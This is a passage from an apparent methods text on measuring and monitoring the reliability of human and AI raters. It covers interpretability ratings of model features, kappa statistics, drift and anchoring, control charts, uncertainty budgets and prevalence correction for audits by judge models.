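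That explanation may be right, but the 78.4% doesn't support it. Two people who each pick at random among three neighbouring scores, such as 3, 4 and 5, will be within one point 78% of the time and agree exactly 33% of the time, close to the observed 78.4% and 32.1%. If experts were merely stricter, the rater share would be large, and experts and beginners would still rank the explanations in a similar order. The intraclass correlation used here combines the rater share with the rest of the disagreement, so it can't test whether experts were merely stricter.

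### One rating per feature in the early studies

Early studies of sparse autoencoders used human ratings mainly to compare designs. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) tested whether the features of its new design were as easy to interpret as those of the standard one. Raters saw features in random order, without knowing which design they came from, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each was interpretable.

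Five raters judged 150 features of one language model, and seven judged 192 features of another. The raters' assignments add up to these totals, so each feature got a single rating. This was reasonable for the study's purpose, because every rater judged both designs, so a lenient rater raised both scores, and rating new features gave a broader sample than rating the same ones again. On a scale from 0 for "no" to 2 for "yes", the new design scored 0.13 higher, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The researchers concluded that the two designs were at least comparable.

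Because each feature received only one rating, the design can't establish whether a second person would have rated it the same way. It also can't separate variation due to the features themselves from variation due to how a particular rater judged a particular feature or to the occasion of the rating. It can only detect differences in how strict the raters were overall, and the evidence for these was weak. A test for differences between raters gave p = 0.03 for one language model and p = 0.13 for the other. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took this as a sign that the labels had a significant subjective component.

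Two other rating exercises from 2024 have the same limitation. For JumpReLU autoencoders, a later design, five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 autoencoders. The researchers pooled the 405 answers to compare the designs, which turned out similar, not to compare raters on the same feature. For autoencoders trained on a model's attention layers, the parts that move information between words, two of the researchers inspected 30 features per autoencoder between them. They judged 80% of the features in one layer interpretable, with a 95% interval of 61% to 92%. The researchers expected some overconfident interpretations and some missed abstract patterns, but the interval only accounts for chance in which 30 features they drew.

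### Several raters on the same features

More recent work has had several people judge the same features. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), four people and two language models judged pictures meant to show what 100 features of a vision model respond to. Each rater described what a set of four pictures had in common and scored its clarity from 1 to 4, without knowing which of three methods had produced it.

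The average scores show raters differing over particular items. People scored two older methods almost equally, at 1.92 and 1.95, while Gemini scored them 2.57 and 1.90. A difference in strictness would have raised or lowered both scores, so Gemini must have responded to something in the first method's pictures that the people didn't value. Both the people and Gemini scored the third method, the researchers' own, highest.

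To measure agreement, Zhou and colleagues mapped the descriptions to points in a space where similar meanings lie close together, then calculated how widely the points spread. This suits free descriptions, which lack the fixed categories that kappa requires. Descriptions for the new method had the smallest spread, 0.2505 compared with 0.2643 and 0.2917. However, these numbers have no natural scale, and descriptions from raters who all wrote "some kind of texture" would also have a small spread.

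Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, used more familiar statistics. They built an agent that describes which inputs activate a feature, which words the feature makes more likely and how the two are connected. For example, a feature might respond to "cat" and promote "cute". Two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders judged the same 40 features, without seeing each other's answers or the agent's scores:

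| Judgement | Permitted answers | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility of the connection | 1 to 5 | 92.5% within one point | 0.841 (weighted) |
| Plausibility of at least 4 | Yes or no | 92.5% | 0.826 |
| Type of connection | Same concept, different but linked, no link | 70.0% | 0.576 |

People may agree much better about plausibility than about the type of connection, but the figures of 0.84 and 0.58 don't establish this, because the first is a weighted kappa and the second is unweighted. Weighted kappa counts a disagreement by the square of its size, so a difference of one point counts as 1 and a difference of four points counts as 16. Suppose two raters' scores have the same average and a standard deviation of 1.3, and the raters differ by one point on half of the features and agree exactly on the rest. Their weighted kappa is 0.85, even though they agree exactly only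 half the time. Unweighted kappa counts a near miss as a full disagreement.

For the type of connection, raw agreement of 0.700 and a kappa of 0.576 imply chance agreement of 0.29. With three categories, chance agreement can't fall below 0.33 if both raters use each category at the same rate. The two researchers must therefore have used the categories at different rates, so at least part of their disagreement was about where one category ends and another begins.

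The sample's size and selection limit how far these results extend. With 40 features, the 95% interval for 70% agreement runs from 55% to 82%. Liu and colleagues also chose the features to cover low, middle and high scores, which makes sense for testing raters but widens the differences between items and so tends to raise kappa. Because 80% of the agent's 250 interpretations passed all its tests after refinement, two people as skilled as these raters would probably get a lower kappa on a random sample of them.

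### A 97.3% match with a correlation of 0.74

The unit of comparison matters as much as the formula. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-5-mini to score how well people can understand features. A model first writes an explanation of a feature. GPT-5-mini then reads 15 new passages and uses the explanation to predict which of them activate the feature. The feature's score is the share of correct predictions. To check this procedure, three people did the whole task themselves for 30 features, making 450 predictions each.

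The annotators' predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between their scores and the model's was only 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 for individual annotators. The two figures can differ because the first compares single predictions and the second compares scores for features.

Most features scored high, with averages around 0.92 for most of the autoencoders in the study, which leaves little room for features to differ. Each mismatch moves a feature's score by 1/15, or 0.067, and at a mismatch rate of 2.7%, a feature has 0.4 mismatches on average. If these are as likely to raise the score as to lower it, the difference between the human and model scores has a standard deviation of about 0.042. A correlation of 0.74 then implies that scores vary across features with a standard deviation of only about 0.06, less than one prediction out of 15. If that standard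 deviation were 0.15, the same 97.3% match would give a correlation of 0.96.

The match rate supports using the model in place of these annotators to predict activations, but the correlation is too weak to justify using it to rank individual features that score nearly the same. Jin and colleagues mainly compared averages over many features, where individual mismatches partly cancel out.

The study compared each annotator with the model but not with the other annotators. The three annotators disagreed with the model on 2.2%, 3.3% and 2.4% of predictions. Each prediction is a yes or a no, so whenever two annotators disagreed with each other, exactly one of them disagreed with the model. No two annotators can therefore have disagreed on more than 3.3% + 2.4% = 5.7% of predictions.

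Unlike judgements of plausibility, predictions of whether a feature was active on a passage can be checked against the network's recorded activations. A tester can therefore calculate each person's sensitivity and specificity directly and needs agreement only as a supplement.

### When everyone misses the same thing

Marks and colleagues also collected ratings from crowdworkers, in addition to the feature labels they used for their classifier. The workers saw the words and passages on which a feature was most active, wrote a description of the feature and scored its interpretability from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8, compared with 32.6 for single neurons. These scores measure how clear a pattern the workers thought they saw, and a worker can be confident about the wrong pattern.

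Measuring agreement is unlikely to reveal an error that raters share. For example, a feature might mark the ends of clauses, while most of the passages shown to raters happen to come from court judgments. Two raters could independently label the feature "legal language" and call it easy to interpret. They would agree completely, but both would be wrong. Adding more raters who read the passages the same way would make the wrong label look more reliable.

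Training raters to agree can make this worse. Guidelines tailored to one project can raise agreement within a research group while making its annotations diverge from those of other groups. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), which had experts rate material for a system that writes education plans, cites a 2023 annotation protocol called LEAP on this point. Raters following a guideline to "name the subject matter" would probably agree more, but they would miss every feature that responds to sentence structure.

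Raters with a different background would help, because a linguist is more likely to notice clause endings. A more direct check is to test the feature on new passages, using recipes full of clause endings and legal phrases without any. If the feature is active on the recipes but not on the legal phrases, both workers were wrong to label it as legal language, even though they agreed.

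## Detecting drift and deciding when to recalibrate

The hypothetical rater's sensitivity of 0.88 and specificity of 0.94 describe their judgments during the test. Drift is a later change in those rates, or in how the rater understands the concept. Comparing raters with one another can miss drift, because the same conditions may shift all their judgments in the same direction.

### Rare concepts can make a rater stricter or looser

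In the calculations so far, we have assumed that the rater's two rates are the same whether half of the photographs show stripes or only 10% do. Real raters may change their standard when a concept becomes rare.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening. They spread these over nine months, so the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later judged all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, they missed only 12%. They also gave more false alarms in the laboratory, 27% compared with 20% in routine screening, though that difference could be due to chance.

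The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so prevalence may not explain the whole difference. But if the invented rater's miss rate also rose from 12% to 30%, sensitivity in working use would be 0.70, and a balanced test wouldn't reveal the drop.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found a shift in the opposite direction. They showed 21 students 1,000 dots each, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. When the share stayed at 50%, students' judgments didn't shift.

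The concept of blue still widened when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they offered $10 to the five most consistent participants. Concepts also widened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether written research proposals were unethical.

Feedback may explain part of the contradiction. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), 51 people judged 600 dots with feedback after each answer and 600 without. In both conditions, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after 200 dots. People became stricter about what counted as blue when they got feedback and looser when they didn't. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed.

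The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice they rarely answer "blue" and compensate by saying it more often, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and say "blue" less often.

This account isn't enough to predict what a particular rater will do. Radiologists rarely learn right away whether a screening decision was right, yet those in the hospital study missed more cancers. Lyu and colleagues also cite a study in which fingerprint examiners became stricter with feedback but didn't shift in either direction without it. A tester therefore has to monitor both misses and false alarms.

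### Practice and tiredness

Judgements can also change as raters gain experience. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, asked 25 people to mark techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in dialogues. Each person judged 30 dialogues, then about 174 others, then the first 30 again from scratch. On average, people kept 65% of their original labels for a technique. The total number of labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, so a tester who tracked only the total would have missed the change in judgements.

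The annotators had become faster and more confident, and the researchers suggest that they had also become more competent. As evidence, the researchers report that a language model predicted the labels on the other dialogues slightly better when given the later labels as examples. But nobody knew the correct labels, and the annotators had attended a session to clarify the task after the first round. The later labels and the labels used to test the model both date from after that session, so they may match better because the annotators were applying the same interpretation.

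The annotators found the last round more demanding than the first, so tiredness may also have contributed. Placing repeated items early and late in each session is one way to separate tiredness from learning. Errors that increase during a session and fall again the next morning suggest tiredness, while a change that persists after a rest suggests that the annotator now understands the concept differently.

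Hidden repeats can measure such changes without an answer key. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) had two annotators decide whether uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers were annoying. In each batch, 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers. In a smaller set, one annotator gave the same label to all ten repeats, but ten is too few to show much. Repeats also can't show whether the earlier or the later answer is correct.

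### Pull towards the model's answer

People who correct a model's concepts often see its answer before giving their own. Their judgements may then move towards that answer, an effect called anchoring.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how GPT-4's suggestions affected the labels of 410 people who were identifying themes in quotes from community conversations. Five people judged each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. These majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when annotators worked unaided, and by 81% to 87% when they saw its suggestions, depending on how the screen presented them.

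If a team used the assisted labels as an answer key, GPT-4 would appear to have improved even though it hadn't changed. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels and is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. Some of the suggestions may have been better than what people chose unaided, but the experiment had no independent answers to check this.

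In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers knew the correct values and had planted errors among the figures. Participants caught 82% of wrong digits but just 31% of errors that they could spot only if they understood the task's rules. Some participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures, including fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy didn't fall. Everyone saw a suggested figure, so the study can't show how many mistakes the suggestions caused.

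*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found that people's assessments moved towards the AI's advice whether or not following it would make them more accurate, and that the effect was stronger under time pressure.

Raters may be less swayed by the model's value if they answer before seeing it. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), people who labelled posts before seeing AI suggestions changed only about 16% of their decisions afterwards, and about half of their final labels still differed from the AI's. Schroeder and colleagues used a different task, so comparing the two results can't prove that the order caused the difference.

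Anchoring can also make a test misleading. If the model's displayed value is right on 19 of 20 reference items, a rater who accepts every value will make only one mistake and appear very reliable. The test needs to include enough items on which the displayed value is wrong.

### Has the rater changed, or the work?

A change in a rater's answers doesn't prove that the rater has drifted. Suppose the invented rater's share of "present" answers rises from 14% to 22%. The rater's specificity may have fallen to 0.85:

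0.10 × 0.88 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.223

Or the rater may be judging exactly as before while striped chests have become twice as common:

0.20 × 0.88 + 0.80 × 0.06 = 0.224

Reference items can separate these explanations if the tester uses old items as well as new ones from current work, and shows the model's value on some but not others:

| What has changed | Old items, model's value hidden | New items, model's value hidden | Old items, model's value shown |
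|---|---|---|---|
| The rater's standard | More errors | More errors | More errors |
| The items, for example because a new camera gives blurrier pictures | No change | More errors | No change |
| The model, if the rater leans on its answers | No change | No change | Errors rise or fall with the model's |

The old items need to come from a large stock so that the rater doesn't recognise them. The causes can also occur together. If striped birds become rare and the rater's standard shifts in response, errors on old items will reveal the drift, and the change in prevalence will help explain it.

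New instructions change which answers count as correct as well as how raters judge, so a rater's score can shift even when their answers stay the same, as happened under the stricter definition of stripes. After any revision, the tester should check the answer key against the new wording and start a new record.

When the rater is a model, switching to another version means starting again with a new rater. Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, used Gemini models to score recorded conversations from 1 to 5. One newer version ranked the recordings about as well as the original did, but scored audio clarity 1.5 points below the human average. The researchers recommend checking absolute scores after every change of model, because checking only the rankings would have missed this gap.

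### Watching for errors on 20 items a week

Factories track errors on a control chart, which plots the number found in each period against a limit set in advance. Suppose the tester does the same for the invented rater by mixing 20 unmarked photographs of plain chests into each week's work and counting the false "present" answers. At a specificity of 0.94, the tester expects an average of 1.2 a week, and investigates if there are four or more.

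A rater who hasn't changed will sometimes reach that limit by chance. The probability in any one week is

1 − Σ C(20, k) × 0.06ᵏ × 0.94²⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.029,

where k runs from 0 to 3 and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 20. This means a false alarm in 2.9% of weeks, or about one every 35 weeks.

If specificity falls to 0.85, the same formula with 0.15 and 0.85 gives a probability of 0.35. The chart therefore takes an average of 1/0.35, or about three weeks, to detect the fall, but 11% of such falls will go undetected for five weeks. In the meantime, the probability that a "present" answer is right drops from 62% to 39% at the working prevalence of 10%.

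More items shorten the wait. The limits below keep false alarms at about 3% of weeks or less:

| Plain chests a week | Alarm at | Weeks with a false alarm | Chance of catching a fall to 0.85 in a given week | Average wait for a fall to 0.85 | Average wait for a fall to 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 2.9% | 0.35 | 2.8 weeks | 7.5 weeks |
| 40 | 6 | 3.1% | 0.57 | 1.8 weeks | 4.8 weeks |
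| 60 | 8 | 2.6% | 0.70 | 1.4 weeks | 4.0 weeks |
| 100 | 12 | 1.7% | 0.84 | 1.2 weeks | 3.4 weeks |

Going from 20 to 40 items a week makes it possible to detect the larger fall about a week sooner, but going from 60 to 100 gains less than two days. Even 20 a week is 1,040 a year, so most testers will have to reuse some. Evans and colleagues inserted only 100 cases in nine months, and each of the 14 radiologists saw about eight. That was enough to study the group but far too few to monitor each radiologist.

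The tester can also carry information over from week to week instead of adding items. In a cumulative sum chart, the tester adds the week's false "present" answers to a running total, subtracts 2, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. With 20 items a week and an alarm when the total reaches 3, false alarms occur about once every 81 weeks instead of every 35. Detecting a fall to 0.85 takes only slightly longer, at 3.4 weeks on average.

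The tester can detect a loosening standard with plain chests, but needs striped ones to detect an increase in misses. With 20 striped chests a week and an alarm set at six or more misses, false alarms occur in 2.6% of weeks. If sensitivity falls from 0.88 to 0.70, a drop like the difference in the mammogram study, the alarm has a 0.58 probability of going off in a given week.

All these figures assume the starting rates are right. The original test put the rater's specificity between 0.88 and 0.97. If it was 0.88 all along, a limit of four would raise an alarm in 21% of weeks even without drift. Repeated alarms soon after the start may therefore mean that the original test overestimated the rater's specificity.

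### After an alarm

An alarm calls for an investigation, because it doesn't identify the cause. A reasonable order is:

1. Check the answer key for the items the rater got wrong, and look for something they have in common, such as shadows.
2. Give the rater old and new reference items with the model's value hidden, to see whether the photographs or the model have changed.
3. If the rater has drifted, set aside the rater's new judgements until a retest. Revise the instructions if they are unclear, and retrain the rater on examples.
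4. Retest with unmarked items that the rater hasn't seen, in the usual mix. If specificity were still 0.85, 100 plain chests would produce 12 or more false "present" answers 84% of the time.
5. Use the retest to estimate new error rates, then decide which past judgements to check again.

Retraining can shift a rater's standard. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, had 803 people classify pictures of skin lesions as melanomas or moles. After a block with feedback in which half of the lesions were melanomas, people called more lesions melanoma in the next block. When only 20% were melanomas, they became stricter about calling a lesion melanoma. A rater who retrains on equal numbers of striped and plain chests might return to work too ready to see stripes, so the retest should use the same mix as the real work.

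For the same reason, it is safer not to give feedback on monitoring items. Lyu and colleagues suggest adding known cases to experts' work, with immediate feedback, but say the effects of such occasional feedback are unknown. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found evidence that inserting known cases shifted people's standard, but no convincing evidence that it made them better at telling tumours from normal tissue.

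Drift may have started before the last week without an alarm, because a rater whose specificity has fallen to 0.85 still passes a week with probability 0.65. Such a rater has about a 5% chance (0.65⁷) of passing seven weeks in a row, so the tester should look back at least seven weeks. With 100 items a week, two weeks would be enough.

The tester can find nearly all the extra errors from that period by rechecking only the "present" answers. Suppose the rater judges 400 photographs a week, or 2,800 over the seven weeks. At a specificity of 0.85, about 620 of the answers are "present", less than a quarter of the total, and 61% of those are wrong. Only about 1.5% of the "absent" answers are wrong, roughly the same as before the drift. If 620 is still too many to recheck, the tester can start with answers that changed a model's output or an audit verdict. If misses had increased instead, the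 tester would have to search the much larger set of "absent" answers.

### How often to recalibrate

Calibration laboratories commonly choose an instrument's first recalibration interval based on experience with similar instruments. They lengthen the interval if the instrument is still within its limits at its next calibration, and shorten it if it isn't. Between calibrations, they check the instrument against a stable standard of their own. If they find a fault, they consider whether it affected earlier results.

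The same approach can work for raters. The weekly items are the check between calibrations, and a full test like the original 200-item one is the recalibration. A tester might repeat the full test after a month, then wait two months before the next one if the rater passes, or two weeks if the rater fails. These intervals are only a starting point, since the right ones depend on how quickly the raters drift and how much harm their errors cause.

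Many instruments wear gradually, but a rater's standard can change overnight when someone explains the concept differently. Scheduled retests are therefore not enough, and a new definition, a new model, a large change in prevalence or a long break should each prompt another.

Recent AI projects vary in how closely they follow this practice. *ADAPTS* (Vail, Cicconet and colleagues, 2026) used clinicians' ratings of depression and anxiety to assess an automated system. The clinicians trained until their intraclass correlation was at least 0.8, then had weekly calibration and quality checks to prevent drift. The paper doesn't report whether their ratings drifted.

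Sayyad and colleagues calibrated their three human raters once. Each rater scored the same five conversations alone, and then they met with a moderator to discuss their disagreements and settle how to interpret the scoring guide. They left the wording of the guide's reference points unchanged and recorded their interpretations only informally. They then scored 209 recordings. On speech clarity, one rater's average was 3.74 and another's was 4.85, so the meeting had not given them a common standard.

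In the terms used for the shop scale, such a meeting is an adjustment, because it tries to change how the raters judge. The raters then need a new calibration on items they haven't discussed. What they agreed also needs to go into the written definition. Otherwise a new rater will follow the old wording, and nobody will be able to tell whether the new rater's scores differ from the first group's because of drift or because only the first group had heard the rule.

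## Adding up the uncertainty

Several sources of uncertainty remain after a tester has followed the procedures so far. The error rates come from only 200 items, the answer key may contain mistakes, and the rater's judgments may have drifted since the test. A reader told that an auditor found a concept in 1.8% of a model's outputs needs to know how far off that figure could be. Metrologists work this out with an uncertainty budget, a table that lists each source of uncertainty, its size and how much it contributes to the total.

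### The budget for a bag of apples

The method comes from the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement, known as the GUM, which was reissued as JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008). The guide has since gained other parts, but JCGM (2023) still lists the 2008 text as the one that covers the basic formula. For the grocer's bag of apples, the steps are:

1. Write the result as a function of its inputs. The mass is the reading (754 grams) minus the scale's known error (4 grams), plus a correction for a counter that may not be level (0 grams, as far as the grocer knows).
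2. Give each input a standard uncertainty, which is its doubt expressed as a standard deviation.
3. Multiply each standard uncertainty by a sensitivity coefficient, which is how much the result changes when that input changes by one unit. Here every coefficient is 1 or −1.
4. Square these contributions, add them and take the square root.
5. Multiply the total by a coverage factor, usually between 2 and 3, to get an interval that very probably contains the true value.

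Suppose single readings scatter with a standard deviation of 0.7 grams. The grocer estimated the scale's error by averaging ten readings, so the standard uncertainty of that estimate is 0.7/√10 = 0.22 grams, plus a negligible 0.025 grams from the reference weight's certificate. The grocer judges that the counter can't change a reading by more than 1 gram either way. If every value in that range is equally likely, the standard uncertainty is 1/√3 = 0.58 grams. The total is √(0.7² + 0.22² + 0.025² + 0.58²) = 0.94 grams. Doubling that gives a margin of about 2 grams, so the grocer reports the weight as 750 grams, give or take 2.

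In general, for a result y = f(x₁, …, x_N),

u(y)² = Σ [cᵢ u(xᵢ)]², where cᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ.

The grocer estimates the scatter from repeated readings and the limit on the counter's effect by judgement, but the GUM treats both as standard deviations and adds them the same way. This is useful for raters, because some of the uncertainty about them can only be estimated by judgement.

The formula assumes that the errors in the inputs are unrelated. JCGM gives an example in which they are related. A laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard, which is uncertain by 0.1 ohms, and connects them in series. The formula gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohms for the total resistance. The correct figure is 1 ohm, because an error in the standard shifts all ten values in the same direction.

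### What to report with a category

The GUM covers quantities, but an answer of "present" has no standard deviation. One way to express its uncertainty is the fraction of answers that differ from the reference, as in the vocabulary by Nordin and colleagues. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry's online compendium gives an example under *examination uncertainty*, in which a laboratory finds *E. coli* in a urine sample with 20% uncertainty. The laboratory can add that the bacterium might instead be *Salmonella* or *Shigella*.

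For the invented rater, this fraction is 0.09 on the balanced test and 0.066 at the working prevalence of 10%. It is easy to calculate from reference items, but it gives every answer the same uncertainty. At 10% prevalence, the rater's "present" answers are wrong 38% of the time and the "absent" answers only 1.4% of the time. With more than two categories, the fraction also doesn't show which alternatives are likely, so the laboratory has to list them in a comment.

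Bilson and colleagues at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, propose the other option, which is to report a probability for every category, such as "striped 62%, plain 38%". This format keeps the information that the fraction loses, but it requires an estimate of the prevalence. It also doesn't show that the 62% could be anywhere from 42% to 79%, or whether the uncertainty comes from a rater's mistakes or from a definition that leaves the answer open.

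Bilson and colleagues compare seven ways to compress the probabilities into one number, all of which give 0 when one answer has a probability of 100%. For "striped 62%, plain 38%", the most common one, information entropy, gives 0.96 out of a maximum of 1, and Wilcox's variation ratio gives 0.76. Both give the same values for "striped 38%, plain 62%", so neither shows which answer is more likely. The researchers therefore recommend using the full set of probabilities in any later calculation.

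Mari, Narduzzi and colleagues, in *Foundations of uncertainty in evaluation of nominal properties* (2020), suggest reporting the chosen category with its probability, which they call "examination confidence". If a system that reads letters gives a 0.80 chance of "a", 0.15 of "d" and 0.05 of "o", it could report "a" with a confidence of 0.80, or "a or d" with 0.95. A rater who is allowed to answer "not visible" could likewise report two answers when both remain plausible.

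Once a category has a probability, it can enter a budget. Suppose a later calculation gives z₁ if the concept is present and z₀ if it is absent, and the probability of "present" is p. Then

expected result = p z₁ + (1 − p) z₀

variance = p(1 − p)(z₁ − z₀)².

To count striped chests, we set z₁ = 1 and z₀ = 0. Among 142 photographs that the rater calls "present", the expected number of striped chests is 0.62 × 142 = 88, with a standard deviation of √(142 × 0.62 × 0.38) = 5.8. This standard deviation doesn't account for error in the 62% figure, which would affect all 142 photographs in the same direction, like the error in the resistors' common standard. If the true figure is between 42% and 79%, the expected number is between 60 and 112.

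### Three raters judge one photograph

Asking more people is the usual way to reduce doubt about a single item. Suppose three raters, each with the invented rater's error rates, judge a photograph, and the majority says "present". If their errors are independent, at least two of them say "present" on

0.88³ + 3 × 0.88² × 0.12 = 96.0% of striped chests

0.06³ + 3 × 0.06² × 0.94 = 1.0% of plain chests.

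At 10% prevalence, the probability of a striped chest is therefore 0.10 × 0.960/(0.10 × 0.960 + 0.90 × 0.0104) = 0.91, compared with 0.62 for one rater. Bayesian methods for combining crowdworkers' votes on a model's features use the same reasoning.

Now suppose half of each error rate is shared. Misleading photographs make all three raters miss the stripes on 6% of striped chests and see stripes on 3% of plain ones. On the remaining photographs, the raters make independent errors, at rates that keep each rater's overall totals at 12% of striped chests missed and 6% of plain chests wrongly marked as striped.

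| Errors | Majority says "present" on striped chests | Majority says "present" on plain chests | Probability of stripes after a majority "present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 96.0% | 1.0% | 0.91 |
| Half shared | 92.9% | 3.3% | 0.76 |
| All shared | 88.0% | 6.0% | 0.62 |

Testing each rater alone would give the same results in all three rows. If every error is shared, the second and third raters add nothing. If half the errors are shared, even an unlimited number of raters would raise the probability only to 0.78, because the majority would still be wrong on the misleading photographs.

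Shared errors also make a unanimous vote weaker evidence. With independent errors, the probability of stripes is 0.997 after a unanimous vote of "present" and 0.75 after a two-to-one vote for "present". With half the errors shared, it is 0.74 after the unanimous vote and 0.87 after the split. The split is then stronger evidence because it rules out the photographs that mislead everyone. This reversal depends on the assumption that a misleading photograph misleads all three raters, but it shows that unanimous answers aren't always the most trustworthy.

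To estimate how much error is shared, the tester can give all three raters the same reference items. Out of 100 photographs of plain chests, all three would wrongly say "present" for an average of 0.02 photographs if their errors were independent, 3 if half were shared and 6 if all were. Even one such photograph therefore suggests shared errors, although the tester should first check that the answer key isn't wrong. If half the errors are shared, a set of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one photograph that all three get wrong.

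It is simpler to treat the three raters as one panel and measure the error rates of its majority vote directly. Those rates include the effect of shared errors without assuming how those errors arise, as long as the reference photographs are as misleading as the working ones.

### Thirty "present" answers out of 400

An auditor often needs a rate rather than a verdict on each item. Suppose the invented rater judges 400 items in an audit and calls 30 of them "present", a share r of 7.5%. The Rogan–Gladen correction turns this share into a prevalence. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by splitting r into correct detections and false alarms:

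r = sensitivity × P + (1 − specificity) × (1 − P),

where P is the prevalence. If J stands for sensitivity + specificity − 1, or 0.82, solving for P gives

P = (r + specificity − 1)/J = (0.075 + 0.94 − 1)/0.82 = 1.8%.

The first step of the budget uses this formula as its function. The sensitivity coefficients are 1/J for r, (1 − P)/J for specificity, and −P/J for sensitivity. Each input is a share p of n items, so its standard uncertainty is √(p(1 − p)/n).

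| Input | Value | Standard uncertainty (points) | Sensitivity coefficient | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share called "present", from 400 audited items | 7.5% | 1.3 | 1.22 | 1.6 |
| Specificity, from 100 absent reference items | 94% | 2.4 | 1.20 | 2.8 |
| Sensitivity, from 100 present reference items | 88% | 3.2 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| **Corrected prevalence** | **1.8%** | | | **3.3** |

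Sensitivity is the least precisely known of the three inputs, but it adds almost nothing to the variance because it matters only for the few items where the concept is present. Specificity accounts for about three quarters of the variance. If none of the 400 items contained the concept, a rater with a specificity of 0.94 would still be expected to call 24 of them "present". The audit had 30 "present" answers, so the estimate of 1.8% is based on the six extra. If the true specificity were 0.92, the expected number of false alarms would be 32, which is more than all the "present" answers in the audit.

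The table also shows where more work would help. The figures below assume that the rater's observed rates stay the same:

| Audited items | Absent reference items | Sampling (points) | Specificity (points) | Total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 4,000 | 100 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 400 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Auditing ten times as many items barely reduces the total uncertainty, and auditing even more could not bring it below 2.8 points. Adding 900 absent reference items nearly halves the total.

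It may take even less work to have the experts who make the answer key judge 200 randomly chosen audit items themselves, without using the rater. The standard uncertainty of the prevalence would then be √(0.018 × 0.982/200), or 0.9 percentage points. About four of the 200 items would contain the concept, so even a few mistakes by the experts would matter.

Lee and colleagues work out when correcting a judge's answers beats this direct method. They assume the judge can assess an unlimited number of items and the experts label the same number either way. With the invented rater's error rates, their condition holds only when the prevalence is between about 10% and 83%. They also tested seven language models as judges on pairs of chatbot replies for which people had recorded a preference. None was accurate enough to beat direct human evaluation on these pairs, though one did so on an easier benchmark.

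### Simulating the result

Doubling the total uncertainty in the first budget gives 1.8% ± 6.5 points, an interval from −4.7% to 8.4%. Part of the interval from this simple formula is impossible, because a prevalence can't be negative.

The International Organization of Legal Metrology, OIML, publishes a 2008 supplement to the GUM for such cases. It recommends a Monte Carlo simulation when the function is too curved for the simple formula, when the distribution of the result is lopsided, or when an estimate is about the same size as its uncertainty. The simulation works as follows:

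1. Draw a random value for each input from a distribution that describes the doubt about it.
2. Put these values into the formula and record the result.
3. Repeat this many thousands of times.
4. Sort the results and take the range that contains the middle 95%.

For the invented audit, each run draws a new number of "present" answers out of 400 and new numbers of correct answers on the 100 present and 100 absent reference items. About 27% of the runs give a negative prevalence. The middle 95% of results lies between about −5% and 7.7%. True prevalence can't be negative, so the auditor can report 0 to 7.7%. An adjusted interval formula that Lee and colleagues recommend gives the same range. The audit hasn't shown that the concept occurs at all, but it suggests that the concept is unlikely to occur in more than about 8% of items. The auditor needs a separate decision rule to judge whether that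 is low enough to accept the model.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used a simulation like this for its corrected shares of similar comments. Each of its 10,000 runs resampled the 82 papers, drew a new sensitivity and specificity for the judge model, and then applied the correction. The resulting intervals include uncertainty from both the sampling of papers and the estimates of the judge's accuracy.

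Like the textbook interval, drawing new rates this way treats a rater who gets 100 out of 100 answers right as perfect. To avoid this, the tester can draw the rate from a beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible rate is after the test. If all rates were equally plausible before the test, a score of 100 out of 100 gives a distribution with an average of 0.99.

### Doubts missing from the table

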